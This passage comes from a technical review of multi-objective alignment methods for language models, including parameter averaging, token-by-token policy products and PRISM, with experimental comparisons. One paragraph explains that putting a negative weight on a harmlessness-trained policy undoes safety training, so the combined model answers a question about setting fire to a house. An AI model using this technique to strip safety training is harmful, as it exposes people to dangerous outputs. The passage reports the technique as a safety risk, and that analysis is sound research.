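Here $\theta_i$ is the full list of parameters in network $i$, not a list of reward weights. Networks are non-linear, so averaging their parameters need not average their behaviour. The method relies on fine-tuning leaving the parameters close together, and on two hypotheses about the result:

- The averaged network earns at least the average of what the separate networks earn, under each of the training rewards.
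- No other network that the same training procedure could reach does better on one reward without doing worse on another.

If the second hypothesis holds, every weighted sum of the rewards has a set of $\lambda$ values that maximises it, though these values may differ from the reward weights. Rame and colleagues proved that the hypotheses hold approximately in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, and otherwise relied on experiments.

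Two summarisation experiments with LLaMA-7b compared averaging model parameters with separate RL runs on different weighted sums of the rewards. Each method was measured by the area between its trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 against 0.340 for RL on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. Averaging was therefore about as good, and it needed only two training runs.

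Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, proved that this success is not guaranteed, since with the usual penalty, sometimes no average of the parameters gives the optimal policy. They also give a simple example of averaging failing. An attention layer multiplies two matrices, so reversing the signs of both leaves its output unchanged, but averaging the reversed layer equally with the original sets both matrices to zero. Fine-tuning is unlikely to reverse a layer this way, but the example shows that two networks can behave identically and still have a useless average.

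The first hypothesis resembles the guarantee of Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) but covers only the rewards used in training, not every reward that is linear in the features.

### Combining probabilities token by token

Shi and colleagues combine the policies while the model is writing. At each step, every model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the algorithm picks the token with the highest

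$$\prod_i \pi_i(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt and text so far})^{w_i}$$

The product formula is exact for whole responses, but normalising it requires a sum over every possible response. Applying the formula one token at a time avoids this sum but ignores the tokens that come later.

Suppose a helpful model and a harmless model each begin half their responses with "Yes" and half with "Maybe". After "Maybe", they continue identically. After "Yes", the helpful model gives instructions 99% of the time and a warning 1% of the time, while the harmless model does the reverse. With equal weights, the exact product begins with "Yes" 17% of the time, because the models assign very different probabilities to what follows "Yes". The token-by-token product begins with "Yes" 50% of the time, because both models give "Yes" that probability as the first word.

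In tests with LLaMA-2 7B models trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, combining the models' outputs at each token gave 12.8% more total reward than averaging their parameters when all three objectives had equal weight. RL on the weighted sum of rewards was better than combining outputs at balancing harmlessness with humour. Combining outputs needs no retraining when the weights change, but every model has to run for each token.

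The method also works with negative weights, which creates a safety problem. With a weight of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the combined model answered a question about setting fire to a house, while a model with averaged parameters repeated one word. Anyone who has the separately trained models could use negative weights to reverse the effect of the harmlessness training.

| Method | Relation to the optimum of a weighted reward sum |
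|---|---|
| RL on the weighted sum | Exact if training finds the optimum |
| Product of whole-response probabilities | Exact if each policy is optimal and all share a reference model and penalty |
| Token-by-token product | Approximate |
| Averaged parameters | Approximate, with no general guarantee |
| Transformed sum, or lowest score in an ensemble | Aims at a different optimum |

### Two comparisons from 2026

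Few papers compare merged scores with merged policies on the same tasks. Two 2026 papers do, both using language models with at most 3 billion parameters.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, tested how well a token-by-token product predicts the result of RL on a combined reward. Most of their policies came from Qwen3-0.6B. They measured reward error, which is 0 if the product achieves the same gain in reward as RL and 1 if it is as far off as the reference model. They also measured the product's divergence from the RL-trained policy, as a fraction of the reference model's. These are the medians when they used the true reward weights:

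| Rewards combined | Mixtures | Reward error | Relative divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple text measures such as readability, policies trained with online RL | 32 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| The same measures, policies trained offline on fixed pairs of responses | 32 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| Four general reward models | 8 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 3 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

For comparison, repeating RL on some of the text-measure mixtures with another random seed gave errors of 0.12 and 0.17, so the product was nearly as accurate as a second training run. With offline training, however, the product achieved a similar reward through different behaviour, and in 19 of 32 cases it was no closer to the trained policy than the reference model was. On helpfulness and harmlessness, fitting the weights to sample responses reduced the error to 0.07, but the better of two simple baselines did equally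 well, and this test covered only three mixtures, which is too few to say much.

In a mathematics test, the product's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the RL-trained model's, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. The best single policy differed from the RL-trained model by up to 10 percentage points in accuracy or 88 tokens in length.

The scale problem also arises here. The training methods for the text measures discard the size of the reward, so a policy moves about equally far from the reference model whether its reward is large or small. When the separate policies move in different directions, averaging partly cancels their changes, and the combined policy stays too close to the reference model. Hamidieh and colleagues corrected this by multiplying the combined change by a factor computed from the policies.

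They also estimated the exact whole-response product for three of the mixtures. It differed measurably from the token-by-token version, but the reward changed by at most 0.03 standard deviations. In all six settings, the exact product was further from the RL-trained policy. So the approximation was not the main source of error in these tests, probably because the trained policies were not perfectly optimal.

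Hamidieh and colleagues treat RL on the summed reward as the target. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) try to outperform it in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*. Their method, PRISM, trains one policy per reward and a "negative" policy on responses that fail on any reward. It then combines the per-reward policies token by token, dividing by the negative policy's probabilities. The policies share one network, differ in a learned prefix, and train together on responses from the combined policy.

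The main baselines were RL on the sum of the rewards, RL on their product, and GDPO, which puts the rewards on a common scale before adding them. In the helpfulness and safety experiments with Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM had a higher average score than the best baseline on three datasets (3.41 vs. 3.26, 3.65 vs. 3.53, and 5.61 vs. 5.57).

The gains on science questions look larger. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.7 overall, against 45.0 for the best baseline, but most of this difference came from following the required answer format. On the harder of the two question sets, PRISM used the right format 81% of the time, against 28% for the best baseline, but its accuracy was only 33.0%, against 30.8%.

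With Qwen2.5-1.5B, Liang and colleagues report that PRISM leads by 71.3 to 63.3. This 8-point lead appears to rest on an arithmetic error, because one of PRISM's averages does not follow from its components as the others do. Recomputing that average gives about 65.9, which reduces the lead to 2.6 points. With Qwen2.5-3B, the lead was 0.6 points.

It's also unclear how much of the gain came from mixing policies. PRISM's derivation uses the same product formula, so a single model trained on the weighted sum of rewards minus the penalty represented by the negative policy would have the same optimum. Any advantage must come from that penalty or from easier training. Liang and colleagues argue that it comes from easier training, because conflicting rewards no longer compete within one update.

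The tool-use tests give this limited support. On the benchmark's own accuracy measure, PRISM scored 53.5 and GDPO scored 52.1. Replacing PRISM's separate positive policies with a shared one reduced its score to 52.6, still above GDPO's. On the other accuracy measure, GDPO scored slightly higher than the full PRISM method, 36.4 to 36.2.

### Products and mixtures

MIRD averages the two policies' probabilities instead of multiplying them. A developer could produce the same kind of mixture by using the first language model with probability $b$ for each response, and the second otherwise. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward that would make this mixture optimal:

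$$r_b(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{b\,e^{k r_1(x,y)}}{Z_1(x)} + \frac{(1-b)\,e^{k r_2(x,y)}}{Z_2(x)}\right)$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the constants that normalise the two policies. This calculation is new. The sum inside the logarithm is large if either term is large, so a response can earn a high reward by doing well on one score alone. MIRD's own fitted reward has to be linear in the features, so it may not reproduce the probability of every response.

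A mixture would usually be a bad way to combine helpfulness and harmlessness. It would refuse a dangerous request about half the time and comply the other half, whereas a product could favour a careful partial answer. A mixture makes more sense when the two scores estimate the same thing and one may be wrong, as with Alice's words and choices.

The methods also differ in what they return. Rewarded soups, token-by-token products and PRISM each return one policy for the weights the developer chooses, while MIRD returns a distribution over rewards. Hamidieh and colleagues do recover a reward from a policy, using

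$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt}$$

This gives back the weighted sum of the original rewards when applied to an exact product of optimal policies, but it doesn't preserve how much those rewards disagreed. A developer could keep some uncertainty by using a distribution over the weights $w_i$ instead of one fixed set, which would be the convex combinations method again. Neither of the 2026 papers tests that method or a mixture.
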